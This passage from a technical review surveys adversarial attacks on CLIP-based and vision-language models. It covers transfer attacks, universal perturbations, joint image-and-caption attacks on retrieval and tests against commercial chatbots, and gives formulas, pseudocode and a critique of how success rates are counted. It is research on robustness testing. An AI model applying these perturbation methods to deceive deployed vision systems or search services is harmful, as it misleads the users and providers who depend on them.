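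But an attack that succeeds on labels can still fail on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran a weaker, gradient-free attack on ImageBind, with a loss that pushed the image away from other labels as well as towards the target. It changed 98% of the labels with an average cosine of only 0.26, but none of the images that BindDiffusion generated from these embeddings received the target label. When they let the attack continue until the cosine averaged 0.37, 38% of the generated images received it.

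An attack can also move the embedding a long way without changing the label. CLIP's embeddings have 512 or more dimensions, but with ten class descriptions, only movement within at most nine dimensions affects the order of the scores. An attack that moved the embedding in the remaining dimensions could ruin an image search without changing zero-shot accuracy. This is one reason FARE, the defence by Schlarmann and colleagues, trains against the push-away objective instead of using a list of labels.

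Attackers can combine these objectives. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, trained a network to produce perturbations using three losses: one pushes the image's embedding away from the original, one moves it away from the correct description and towards the least similar one, and one is a cross-entropy loss on the label. With all three, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 8.9%. Accuracy was 10.6% without the cross-entropy loss and 12.4% without the first loss. These results don't show how well the attack would work without labels, because the second loss also uses the correct label.

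## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they are meant to fool. Someone who wants to mislead a search engine or a commercial chatbot usually has no access to those gradients. They can query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers, but a provider can notice or limit large numbers of queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a targeted attack that receives only labels often needs 5,000 to 50,000. The alternative is to craft an adversarial example on another model and rely on it to fool the target too, which requires no queries. Szegedy and colleagues observed this effect, called transfer, in 2013.

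A transfer test has four steps:

1. Choose a surrogate whose weights are available.
2. Make adversarial examples against it within a stated budget and save them as ordinary image files.
3. Give the files to the target without adjusting them further.
4. Count how many the target gets wrong.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, define the success rate as

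(number of examples z with f(z) ≠ y) / (number of all examples),

where f is the target and y the correct label. This count includes images that the target would have mislabelled anyway. In their results for one adversarially trained network, even very weak attacks "succeed" on about 40% of the images, probably because the network mislabels nearly that many without an attack. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the target's clean error rate stands next to it.

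### A shared encoder

Transfer is easiest when the surrogate and the target contain the same image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share CLIP's frozen ViT-L/14 but have different language models and connect the encoder to them differently. For each model, Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs from COCO, which come with human-written captions, to worsen the model's own captions at ε = 4/255, then gave the altered photographs to the other model. The scores are CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with the human ones, gives rarer phrases more weight, and can exceed 100.

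| Target | Clean | Attacked directly | Attacked through the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 115.5 | 3.1 | 25.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 1.1 | 8.3 |

LLaVA keeps about 22% of its clean score on adversarial examples made with OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo keeps about 10% on examples made with LLaVA. These percentages are approximate because the attacked scores come from 500 images and the clean scores from the whole test set. Attacks made directly on the target are stronger, perhaps because they also follow the gradient through its language model and exploit weaknesses there that the other model doesn't share. But most of the damage transfers even though the attacker doesn't use the target's language model.

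When the attacker had full access to LLaVA, perturbations of 2/255 cut its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, from 74.5% to 2.9%, and perturbations of 4/255 cut it to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write each of six chosen sentences for 25 different pictures. At 2/255 they succeeded all 150 times.

### Models fine-tuned from CLIP

A model trained further from CLIP's weights is a harder target. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, tested DenseCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP's ResNet-50 for object detection. They ran PGD at 8/255 on either CLIP or DenseCLIP and measured the effect on both models. They scored DenseCLIP by mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure for object detection, and CLIP by how often it ranked the right caption first for a picture.

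| Attack | Gradients from | DenseCLIP, mAP | CLIP, right caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0 | 46.24% |
| PGD | CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| PGD | DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08% |
| Joint optimisation | both at once | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| MT-AdvCLIP | both, one after the other | 5.1 | 0.24% |

Each PGD attack ruins the performance of the model it was made for and hardly affects the other. The third row shows why a failed transfer is poor evidence of robustness. CLIP keeps 91% of its score against examples made on DenseCLIP, although a direct attack with the same budget reduces that score to almost nothing. DenseCLIP was a poor surrogate, even though it is derived from CLIP, so the test does not measure CLIP's resistance to attack.

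Optimising both losses at once didn't help much. Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients often point in different directions and that the detector's tends to dominate. Their method, MT-AdvCLIP, therefore splits the perturbation budget. It first uses 6/255 against the detector, then adds up to 2/255 to move CLIP's output away from the original. The order matters because the later perturbation partly undoes the earlier one. With the same split but CLIP first, the detector lost 98.0% of its score and CLIP only 14.5%.

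MT-AdvCLIP uses the gradients of both models, so it is not a black-box attack. Its success on CLIP is unsurprising, because a white-box budget of 2/255 is enough to break CLIP, but the result shows that one picture can make both models fail. On ZegCLIP, a segmentation model built on CLIP's ViT-B/16, the same split cut the segmentation score by 74.9% and CLIP's retrieval score by 91.7%.

Liu and colleagues define success as the relative fall in a score, so their 78.8% for DenseCLIP means that mAP fell from 24.0 to 5.1, not that 78.8% of the pictures fooled the detector. They also report 89.8% in another table for what appears to be the same setting.

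### What makes examples transfer

An attack that fools the surrogate more often can fool the target less often. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images, while ten small steps fooled it on 99.6%. On seven other undefended networks, FGSM averaged 28.5% and the ten-step attack 19.6%. The extra steps had overfitted the perturbations to details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. Most techniques for improving transfer are designed to prevent such overfitting.

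**Momentum** adds up the gradients of successive steps instead of following only the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(zₜ) / ‖∇L(zₜ)‖₁

zₜ₊₁ = clip(zₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, puts all gradients on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the past to keep. Suppose μ = 1 and one colour value has scaled gradients of 3, 2 and −1 in three successive steps. The running totals are 3, 5 and 4, which are all positive, so the attack keeps raising the value, whereas the third gradient alone would have lowered it. Directions that persist from step to step are more likely to work against other networks too.

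A related group of methods averages the gradient over several points around the current image, or looks for a region where the loss stays high in every direction. The idea is that another network's decision boundary lies in a slightly different place, so an example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may not fool that network, while one in the middle of a broad high-loss region probably will.

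**Random input transformations** change the image before each gradient calculation, for instance by resizing it and padding the edges. This discourages perturbations that work at only one size and position. Later methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, bend it slightly or mix in other images.

**Ensembles** attack several surrogates together by averaging their losses, scores or probabilities. The attack then favours changes that harm all of them.

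**Attacks on intermediate features** disturb the output of a layer inside the surrogate rather than targeting the label. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), for example, masks random parts of the image many times and averages the gradients at that layer to find features that matter for the object. It then suppresses those features. The assumption is that different networks detect similar parts of an object even if they combine them differently.

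Wang, Ge and colleagues ran these methods on the same 1,000 images with the same budget of 16/255. This is much larger than the 2/255 usual in white-box tests of CLIP. The targets were image classifiers, not CLIP models. The table gives success rates in percent, with averages over the seven undefended targets.

| Attack | Technique | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
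| I-FGSM | ten steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | ten steps with momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum, gradients from neighbouring points | 70.8 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| MEF | search for a flat region of high loss | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| DIM | momentum, random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| DEM | several differently resized copies per step | 93.1 | 48.2 | 76.4 |
| OPS | many random transformations and perturbations | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
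| FIA | weighted intermediate features | 71.2 | 12.6 | 39.4 |
| BFA | features sorted into shared and surrogate-specific | 94.1 | 52.7 | 80.7 |

An attack's success depends about as much on the target model as on the method. An attack that uses only momentum fools VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, on more than half of the images, but it fools the Vision Transformer on one in seven.

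### Which reported gains hold up

Momentum, input transformations and averaging over neighbouring points all clearly improve transfer under equal settings, but many of the refinements published since do not. In the benchmark's averages, which include the defended networks and the surrogate itself, 10 of the 21 gradient methods listed after VMI-FGSM do worse than VMI-FGSM. Of the 15 transformation methods listed after DEM, seven do worse than DEM and one ties with it. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which a new method's designers left out strong earlier methods or compared a transformation method only with gradient methods.

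Attacking an ensemble of four convolutional surrogates with equal weights raised the average success rate on four transformer-based targets to 54.4%, from 22.8% with the ResNet-50 alone. The review's own table gives little support for its recommendation to adjust the weights or otherwise reconcile the surrogates' gradients. The four methods it cites reached between 39.7% and 55.3% on the same targets, so the best of them improved on equal weights by less than a percentage point. A method called MBA reached about 71% by sampling many variants of a surrogate through fine-tuning.

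Some of the remaining gains probably come from extra computation. The iterative untargeted attacks in the comparison take ten steps each, but a step may need one gradient or many, depending on how many copies of the image the method evaluates. Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to report the amount of computation alongside the success rate. They also recommend testing saved image files and using the current weights of public classifiers, because newer versions of popular ResNets resist transferred attacks better than older versions do.

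Targeted transfer is much harder. The benchmark allows 300 steps instead of ten, but most methods still rarely produce the chosen label on an unfamiliar network. One of the earlier targeted methods, which directly raises the target's score, succeeds on 22.8% of images with VGG-16 and on 2.4% with the ViT. L2T, a method designed for untargeted attacks that learns which transformations to combine, has the best average, although the review's text ranks a different method first. L2T reaches 41.5% on the ViT.

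### One perturbation for many images

Making an example for each picture takes time, and the attacker needs the picture in advance. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that works on many pictures, including ones the attacker has never had. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built the first ones with a simple loop:

```
input: a set of images, budget ε, desired success rate
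v = 0
repeat until v changes the label of enough images:
    for each image x in the set:
        if the label of x + v is the same as that of x:
            d = smallest extra change that alters the label of x + v
            v = v + d, returned to the budget ε
return v
```

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used DeepFool to compute each update to its perturbations. With an L∞ budget of 10/255, the perturbations changed the labels of roughly 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. These rates count any change in the network's label, even if the first label was wrong. The perturbations also worked on networks they were not computed for, though less often.

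Later methods mostly replace the loop with gradient descent on the average loss over a set of images. AdvCLIP (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to CLIP. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method trains a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that compete during training, to produce a universal perturbation that disrupts whatever task someone later builds on the encoder. X-Transfer (2025) also optimizes one perturbation to work across models and tasks. At each step it attacks a few CLIP encoders chosen from a larger pool, which gives the benefit of a large ensemble without running every encoder each time.

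### From one CLIP model to unrelated classifiers

Xu and colleagues combined most of these techniques in UnivIntruder, which makes universal, targeted perturbations. The attacker needs one public CLIP model, a list of the target model's class names and some public images, but doesn't need the target model's training data or another model trained on it. The default surrogate is an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

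For a public image x with description y, let E be the image encoder and t the text embedding of a description. The attack adds the perturbation v to x, applies a random transformation R and calculates two kinds of difference:

d = E(R(x + v)) − E(x)

dₖ = tₖ − t_y, for every class k on the target's list.

The first is the direction in which the perturbation has moved the image, and the second is the direction from the original description to each class. The scores are the cosines sₖ = cos(d, dₖ), and the loss is the cross-entropy for the chosen class c:

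L = −log( exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ).

Subtracting the original embeddings removes much of what is specific to the public images. If they all have a slight blue tint, the tint affects both terms of d and largely cancels. The attack lowers the loss over 5,000 steps with batches of 64 images, and after each step it brings v back within the budget. The random transformations slightly rotate, shift and scale the picture, flip it, and cover three rectangles of it.

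At 32/255, the perturbations made CIFAR-10 classifiers give the chosen label on 96.5% of images on average. ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, gave the target label "hen" on 67.1% of images on average and included it in their top five answers on 95.4%. A budget of 32/255 is large enough that the perturbations were mostly visible in a small study with ten volunteers, nearly all of whom rated images altered by 16/255 as normal. Reducing the budget to 16/255 lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 71.1%.

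Xu and colleagues then ran three earlier targeted attacks with the same CLIP surrogate. The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen label, averaged over seven families of ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | Surrogate: ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Surrogate: CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7% |

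ImageNet classifiers would look robust if tested with FFT using CLIP as the surrogate, because the attack succeeds only 11.2% of the time. The same classifiers fail far more often when the surrogate was trained on their training data or the attack is better suited to CLIP. A low transfer rate therefore shows a poor match between the surrogate, the method and the target, and is evidence of robustness only if stronger attacks, preferably white-box ones, have also failed.

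UnivIntruder's success rate against ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 2.4% without the random transformations, and to 20.4% when the loss left out the other class names. Using plain embeddings instead of embedding differences lowered the rate by only about 11 points. The choice of surrogate mattered less than the transformations. The average success rate over all seven families was 51.5% with SigLIP in place of CLIP, and 65.0% with ImageBind.

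A query attack can also start from a transferred example. For a ResNet-50 at 16/255, starting from UnivIntruder's perturbation reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350.

### Commercial models

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which image encoders the large commercial models contain, so attackers usually use CLIP models as surrogates and hope the target represents images similarly.

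Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder at 16/255 on three chatbots, using 100 photographs and "hen" as the target. They asked each model to concisely classify the contents of each image, and sorted the answers by what they mentioned.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen recognised as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
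| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The reported success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% include both of the first two rows. If only the first row counts, GPT-4o's rate drops to 16%. Both ways of counting are defensible, but they measure different things. An answer that mentions a monkey and a hen is wrong, but it still tells the user about the monkey.

The same applies to their image search tests, where the reported success rates of 53% for Google and 84% for Baidu include results that only resemble a hen or belong to a similar category. Exact matches made up more than 40% of the results on each of the four services they tested, which is still high for an attack that never queried those services.

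Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, studied why attacks on CLIP's embedding often fail on other vision-language models. They took the 20% of image patches that each model relies on most, and measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. For LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, the overlap was 0.112, about the same as for two random selections (4% of patches shared divided by 36% in either set, or 0.111), even though LLaVA contains that encoder. The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when they instead selected the patches that CLIP associates with a caption of the picture.

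The GDA attack concentrates the perturbation on the patches that match the caption. It pushes the image's embedding away from both the caption and the original image, and also disturbs the patches that belong to each noun phrase. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, it changed captions successfully for 55.4% of images on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. The best earlier attack in the comparison, VT-Attack, reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%.

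The stated budget is 8/255, but the printed formula makes this an average over the image. Each pixel gets

ε × (0.2 + 0.8 × m),

where m is its relevance to the caption divided by the average relevance. A pixel three times as relevant as the average may move by 8 × 2.6, or about 21 colour steps. If the attack follows this formula without a further cap, it has a larger L∞ budget than methods that keep every pixel within eight steps, and part of its advantage may come from that.

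For commercial targets, Zhang, Bai and colleagues added random input transformations and used three CLIP surrogates, ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They ran the earlier attacks with the same transformations and surrogates. Because the attacks on open models used only one surrogate, the higher success rates on commercial models don't show that commercial models are easier to fool.

Unlike GDA, O-Attack, from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is targeted. The attack alters an image within an L∞ budget to make a model describe it as if it were another picture chosen by the attacker. It uses CLIP ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-G/14 as surrogates to bring the altered image closer to the target picture and to several descriptions of that picture.

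Earlier attacks of this kind use only the surrogate's final embedding. Nie and colleagues compared how different layers arrange the same 1,000 images, and found that a surrogate's layers just before the last can resemble those of an open vision-language model more closely than its final layers do. O-Attack therefore averages over several late layers. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates, at rates that can increase during the attack, and it penalises perturbations that work unevenly across surrogates or views of the image.

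The table compares both attacks with an earlier method under the same conditions, VT-Attack for GDA and M-Attack for O-Attack.

| Target | Attack | Goal | Success | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GDA | wrong caption | 80.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GDA | wrong caption | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | GDA | wrong caption | 81.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | O-Attack | chosen content | 77.2% | 29.1% |
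| Claude 4.6 | O-Attack | chosen content | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | O-Attack | chosen content | 80.9% | 38.2% |

Across ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1% and M-Attack 36.2%, but this gap somewhat overstates O-Attack's improvement over earlier work, because the strongest earlier method was only 11.6 points behind it. Nie and colleagues also report that letting a model reason for longer did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes made it more effective. The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, so their figures for GPT-5.4 can't be compared. Together, their results make it hard to argue that secret weights protect commercial models from CLIP-based attacks.

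### Who decides that a caption is wrong

An attack's success is harder to judge from a caption than from a classifier's answer, which either matches the label or doesn't. A caption can leave out the dog, call it a puppy or put it on the wrong sofa, and researchers have to decide which of these differences count as a success. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use another vision-language model to evaluate the captions. This is practical for thousands of captions, but the evaluation can misclassify ordinary differences in wording or detail as effects of the attack.

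Their own results suggest that this happens. One of the weakest attacks in their comparison, which combines PNA and PatchOut, has a success rate of 17.6% on LLaVA. But the CLIP similarity between the original pictures and the captions didn't fall under this attack (0.3153, against 0.3151 without one). An average can hide a few badly wrong captions, so this doesn't prove that the judge was mistaken, but a good part of the 17.6% might have appeared without any attack. Even under GDA, with a success rate of 55.4%, the similarity fell only to 0.2971, which suggests that many of the "wrong" captions still fit the picture fairly well.

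A targeted test can also count a failed attack as a success. For example, if the target picture shows a busy market and the original shows a street with people, a correct description of the original may have enough in common with the target to pass.

Testers need a control for both problems. They can have the model caption the unaltered pictures a second time, along with copies containing random noise of the same size as the attack's changes, then send these captions to the same judge with the same instructions. If the judge reports a 15% success rate for random noise, an attack's 55% success rate probably overstates its effect. A person should also read a sample of the captions, particularly those near the judge's threshold.

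## Attacks on image-text retrieval and on captions

The attacks described so far change only the image. A search engine built on CLIP also handles text, as queries or stored captions, which an attacker may also be able to change. Since 2022, researchers have developed attacks that alter a picture and its caption together, and have tested them mainly on retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The published success rates are easy to misread, partly because papers count successes differently and because changing a word can make a caption false.

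### Recall and attack success rate

In text retrieval, the model ranks captions for a query image, and in image retrieval it ranks images for a query caption. CLIP ranks by cosine similarity in both tasks. Recall at rank 1, or R@1, is the share of queries for which a correct match comes first, and R@10 is the share with a correct match among the first ten.

The usual test uses 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, each with five captions. In text retrieval, each photograph is a query, and the result is correct if any of its five captions ranks first. In image retrieval, each of the 5,000 captions is a query, and only one photograph is correct.

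Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly before an attack and 20 after it. As with classifiers, the attack's success rate depends on which queries are included. It is 75% over the 80 queries the model originally answered correctly, and 80% if every wrong answer after the attack counts as a success. A third measure, the fall in R@1, gives 60 percentage points.

The 75% figure is correct only if the model also answered the last 20 queries correctly before the attack. If it got five of them wrong, the attack spoiled 65 of the 80 queries, or 81%.

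*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculate attack success rates over only the queries that the model answered correctly before the attack. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) appears to divide by all queries. Its text-retrieval rates on Flickr30K are exact multiples of 0.1%, as dividing by 1,000 queries would produce. Most of the rates that Ren and colleagues report for the same CLIP model fit a denominator of 815, which would mean that CLIP answered 81.5% of the image queries correctly without an attack.

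The table shows how much this matters. Both groups attacked CLIP ViT-B/16 with full access to the model. They changed at most one word and shifted each colour value by at most 2/255.

| What the attack changes | Text retrieval, Zhang and colleagues | Text retrieval, Ren and colleagues | Image retrieval, Zhang and colleagues | Image retrieval, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 19.6% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 39.0% |
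| The image | 56.2% | 69.6% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| Both, separately | 64.0% | 78.7% | 51.1% | 84.5% |
| Both, with Co-Attack | 73.8% | 91.7% | 58.1% | 94.8% |

The older count measures the fall in recall, which can't exceed the recall before the attack. On COCO, where retrieval is harder, Co-Attack's success rate for text retrieval is 51.0% by the older count and 97.9% by the newer one. CLIP answered only about half of the queries correctly before the attack, and the attack spoiled nearly all of those answers, so the 51.0% doesn't mean that CLIP withstands half of the attacks.

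### Changing a word or a letter

PGD can't be applied directly to text, because there is no word half a step away from "dog". Text attacks instead try out replacements and limit how many they make. Most of the attacks on retrieval use BERT-Attack, which works in three steps:

1. Replace each word of the caption in turn with a placeholder and measure how far the caption's embedding moves. The word with the largest effect becomes the target.
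2. Use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements. Zhang and colleagues consider ten.
3. Choose the replacement that raises the attack's loss most.

Attacks on captions are usually allowed to change one word. Ren and colleagues note that earlier work limited the number of words replaced but not how much the meaning could change. This is a much weaker restriction than limiting the change in each pixel value to 2/255, which leaves an image looking the same. If an attack replaces "dog" with "cat", the model is right to stop matching the caption to a picture of a dog.

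Character attacks limit the Levenshtein distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Even a distance of 1 can change the meaning. If "bear" becomes "beer", a search engine that returns pictures of beer is working correctly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character attacks because word attacks often fail to preserve meaning, and they cite a study in which 56.5% of the altered sentences changed meaning. For retrieval, they also forbid edits that create new English words. They accept an edit only if it reduces the number of English words in the sentence, so they would allow "bexr" but not "beer".

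Results from Ren and colleagues suggest that word attacks owe much of their success to changes in meaning. They made one-word changes against ALBEF, a retrieval model that adds a third network to combine the outputs of its image and text encoders. These changes fooled CLIP ViT-B/16 on 29.2% of the image queries, while changes made against CLIP itself fooled it on 28.3%. An attack that exploited weaknesses specific to one model should work best on that model. The nearly equal rates suggest that the new caption fits the picture less well, regardless of the model.

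### Co-Attack

Zhang and colleagues noticed that separate attacks on an image and its caption can cancel each other out. In one of their examples, changing only the image changed ALBEF's output from "entailment" (the text follows from the image) to "contradiction". When they also changed the text, without regard to the image, the attack failed.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the embeddings of a picture and its caption are 70° apart, a cosine of 0.34. One attack turns the image embedding by 20° and another turns the text embedding by 15°, each chosen only to move that embedding away from its starting point. If the embeddings turn away from each other, the angle grows to 105° and the cosine falls to −0.26. If they turn in the same direction, with the image embedding moving toward the text embedding, the angle shrinks to 65° and the cosine rises to 0.42, so the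 picture and caption match better than before the attacks.

Co-Attack avoids this by making the second change depend on the first. For CLIP, it works as follows:

1. Change one word so that the caption's embedding moves as far as possible from where it was.
2. Keep the changed caption fixed and run ten steps of PGD on the image to maximise

D(u(z), u(x)) + α · D(u(z), t′).

Here u(z) and u(x) are the embeddings of the altered and original images, and t′ is the embedding of the changed caption. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, and α is 3. The first term pushes the image away from its original embedding, and the second pushes it away from the changed caption. The gradient of the first term is zero at the unaltered image, as in the push-away attack on embeddings, but the gradient of the second generally is not, so PGD has a direction to follow from the start.

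Zhang and colleagues change the text first because a combined objective is hard to optimise over words, while PGD can easily adapt the image to a given text. Ren and colleagues later found that the order also affects how well the attack transfers to other models. Their own attack, made on ALBEF, fooled CLIP ViT-B/16 on 52.5% of the image queries when it changed the text first and on 41.6% when it changed the image first.

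The combined objective clearly helps when the attacker has full access. In Ren and colleagues' re-run, it raised the success rate for text retrieval from 78.7% to 91.7%. But attacking both inputs separately was already more effective than attacking the image alone, so the changes to the two inputs reinforce each other more often than they conflict. The weight α needs little tuning, since results were similar for all values from 1 to 5.

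### Several captions and several image sizes

Co-Attack pushes an image away from one caption, but each Flickr30K photograph has five. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Set-level Guidance Attack* that this explained around half of Co-Attack's failures to transfer to other models. In these cases, the new model matched the attacked image to another of its captions, which was still a correct answer. This happened on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 40.8% of the Co-Attack examples that had fooled ALBEF.

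Their Set-level Guidance Attack, SGA, uses all the captions and several sizes of the image, in three stages:

1. For each caption, replace one word so that the caption's cosine with the original image is as low as possible.
2. Resize the image to several scales, add noise, and use PGD to minimise the sum of the cosines between all these versions and all the changed captions.
3. Return to the original captions and replace one word again, this time to lower the cosine with the altered image.

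With uₛ for the embedding of the image at scale s and tᵢ′ for that of the i-th changed caption, all scaled to length 1, the second stage minimises

Σₛ Σᵢ uₛ · tᵢ′ = Σₛ uₛ · (t₁′ + … + t₅′).

The right-hand side shows that the attack pushes the image away from the captions' average direction. This takes hardly more computation than using a single caption, but it doesn't perfectly match the attacker's goal. A text-retrieval query stays correct if even one of the five captions ranks first, so the highest of the five cosines matters more to the attacker than their sum.

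With full access to CLIP, SGA leaves almost nothing to improve. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, it succeeded on 99.1% of queries in both directions for ViT-B/16, and on 99.4% (text retrieval) and 98.4% (image retrieval) for CLIP's ResNet-101. Lu and colleagues' main claim concerns transfer, though, where they report gains of 9.78% to 30.21% from ALBEF to TCL, a model with a similar design. The re-run confirms a large gain for this pair, from 18.7% to 45.8% for text retrieval. The gains on CLIP are much smaller, as these success rates show:

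| Attack | ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, text retrieval | ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, image retrieval | CLIP ViT-B/16 to ResNet-101, text retrieval | CLIP ViT-B/16 to ResNet-101, image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 8.3% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| One word only (BERT-Attack) | 29.2% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 37.3% |
| Co-Attack | 29.6% | 44.9% | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| SGA | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38.4% | 46.7% |

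When adversarial examples made on ALBEF are used against CLIP, Co-Attack does hardly better than changing one word of the caption and leaving the image unchanged. SGA raises the success rate by about three percentage points for text retrieval and one for image retrieval. When the examples are made on one of the two CLIP models and used against the other, the altered images contribute more, but the changed word still accounts for most of the success.

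Ren and colleagues also tested a defence in which the defender knows which word SGA changed and deletes it. The success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP fell only from 32.4% to 27.9%, so most of the damage came from losing the original word rather than from the word that replaced it. JPEG compression of the image made almost no difference.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMI-Attack, which changes how the attack chooses replacement words. It looks for words with similar vectors in GloVe, a published table of word embeddings, and uses BERT-style prediction only for words that GloVe lacks. It also shares information between the text and image halves of the attack by recording the gradients with respect to the image while it changes the text, then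 using them to guide the perturbations.

In preliminary tests on image retrieval, Fu and colleagues found that GloVe replacements transferred better than dictionary synonyms or words predicted by a language model. They report that CMI-Attack raised transfer from ALBEF to TCL and both CLIP models by 8.11% to 16.75% over the best earlier method. Later comparisons by Ren and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues omit CMI-Attack, so they do not confirm the gain. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, including opposites such as "left" and "right", so the method may transfer well partly because it picks words that make the caption wrong.

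### How much of this complexity is needed

By 2025, attacks had added more image transformations and losses with up to five terms to SGA's three stages. Ren and colleagues went the other way with SimVLA, which makes one change at each stage:

- **Choosing the word.** SimVLA compares each masked caption with the picture instead of with the original caption. For the picture it uses the average embedding of four noisy copies.
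- **Altering the image.** It first drops the word with the least relevance to the picture from the changed caption, so that PGD does not waste effort on it.
- **Replacing a word again.** It leaves out this stage altogether.

When adversarial examples made on ALBEF were tested on CLIP ViT-B/16, SimVLA had success rates of 52.5% for text retrieval and 60.2% for image retrieval. SA-AET, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, reached 37.8% and 50.5%. The table shows the results when Ren and colleagues undid each change separately. In the last row, they replaced SimVLA's optimiser, an existing method that searches for flat regions of high loss, with ordinary PGD.

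| Version | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SimVLA | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| Word chosen from the text alone | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Irrelevant word kept | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| Second text attack kept | 45.8% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary PGD | 50.7% | 59.2% |

The choice of word contributes most for text retrieval. This confirms the idea behind Co-Attack and CMI-Attack that the changes to each input should take the other into account, though the benefit comes mostly from using the image to choose the word.

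Ren and colleagues' case against the third stage is weaker. They argue that repeating the text attack overfits the surrogate. The results for SGA support this. Without the third stage, its examples were slightly less effective on ALBEF, but their success rate on CLIP ViT-B/16 rose from 32.4% to 35.7%. Ren and colleagues also claim that dropping the stage helps, on average, each of the three attacks they checked. Averaged over their 12 measurements per attack, the change is +2.9 points for SGA, +0.9 for an attack called DRA and −0.3 for SA-AET, so the claim doesn't hold for SA-AET, the strongest of the three.

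The third stage also takes little time. Leaving it out shortened SGA's run by 6% and SA-AET's by 4%. SimVLA uses 36% of SA-AET's time and 46% of its graphics memory, and most of that reduction must come from its simpler loss and lighter image processing.

The text budget also affects SimVLA's results more than the image budget does. Allowing a second changed word raised the attack's success rate on text retrieval against CLIP ViT-B/16 from 52.5% to 69.3%, and allowing five raised it to 93.9%. Quadrupling the image budget to 8/255 raised it from 52.5% to only 63.3%. Flickr30K captions are often only around a dozen words long, so a caption with five new words may describe a different picture.

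The same problem affects Ren and colleagues' tests on chatbots, in which they showed altered pairs to commercial models and asked whether the picture and the text matched. SimVLA's reported success rate was 56.4% on GPT-5.4 and 45.2% on GPT-5.5. But if the new word has made the caption false, "no" is the right answer, so a person would have to check the altered captions before these figures could count as error rates.

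### Correcting for the surrogate

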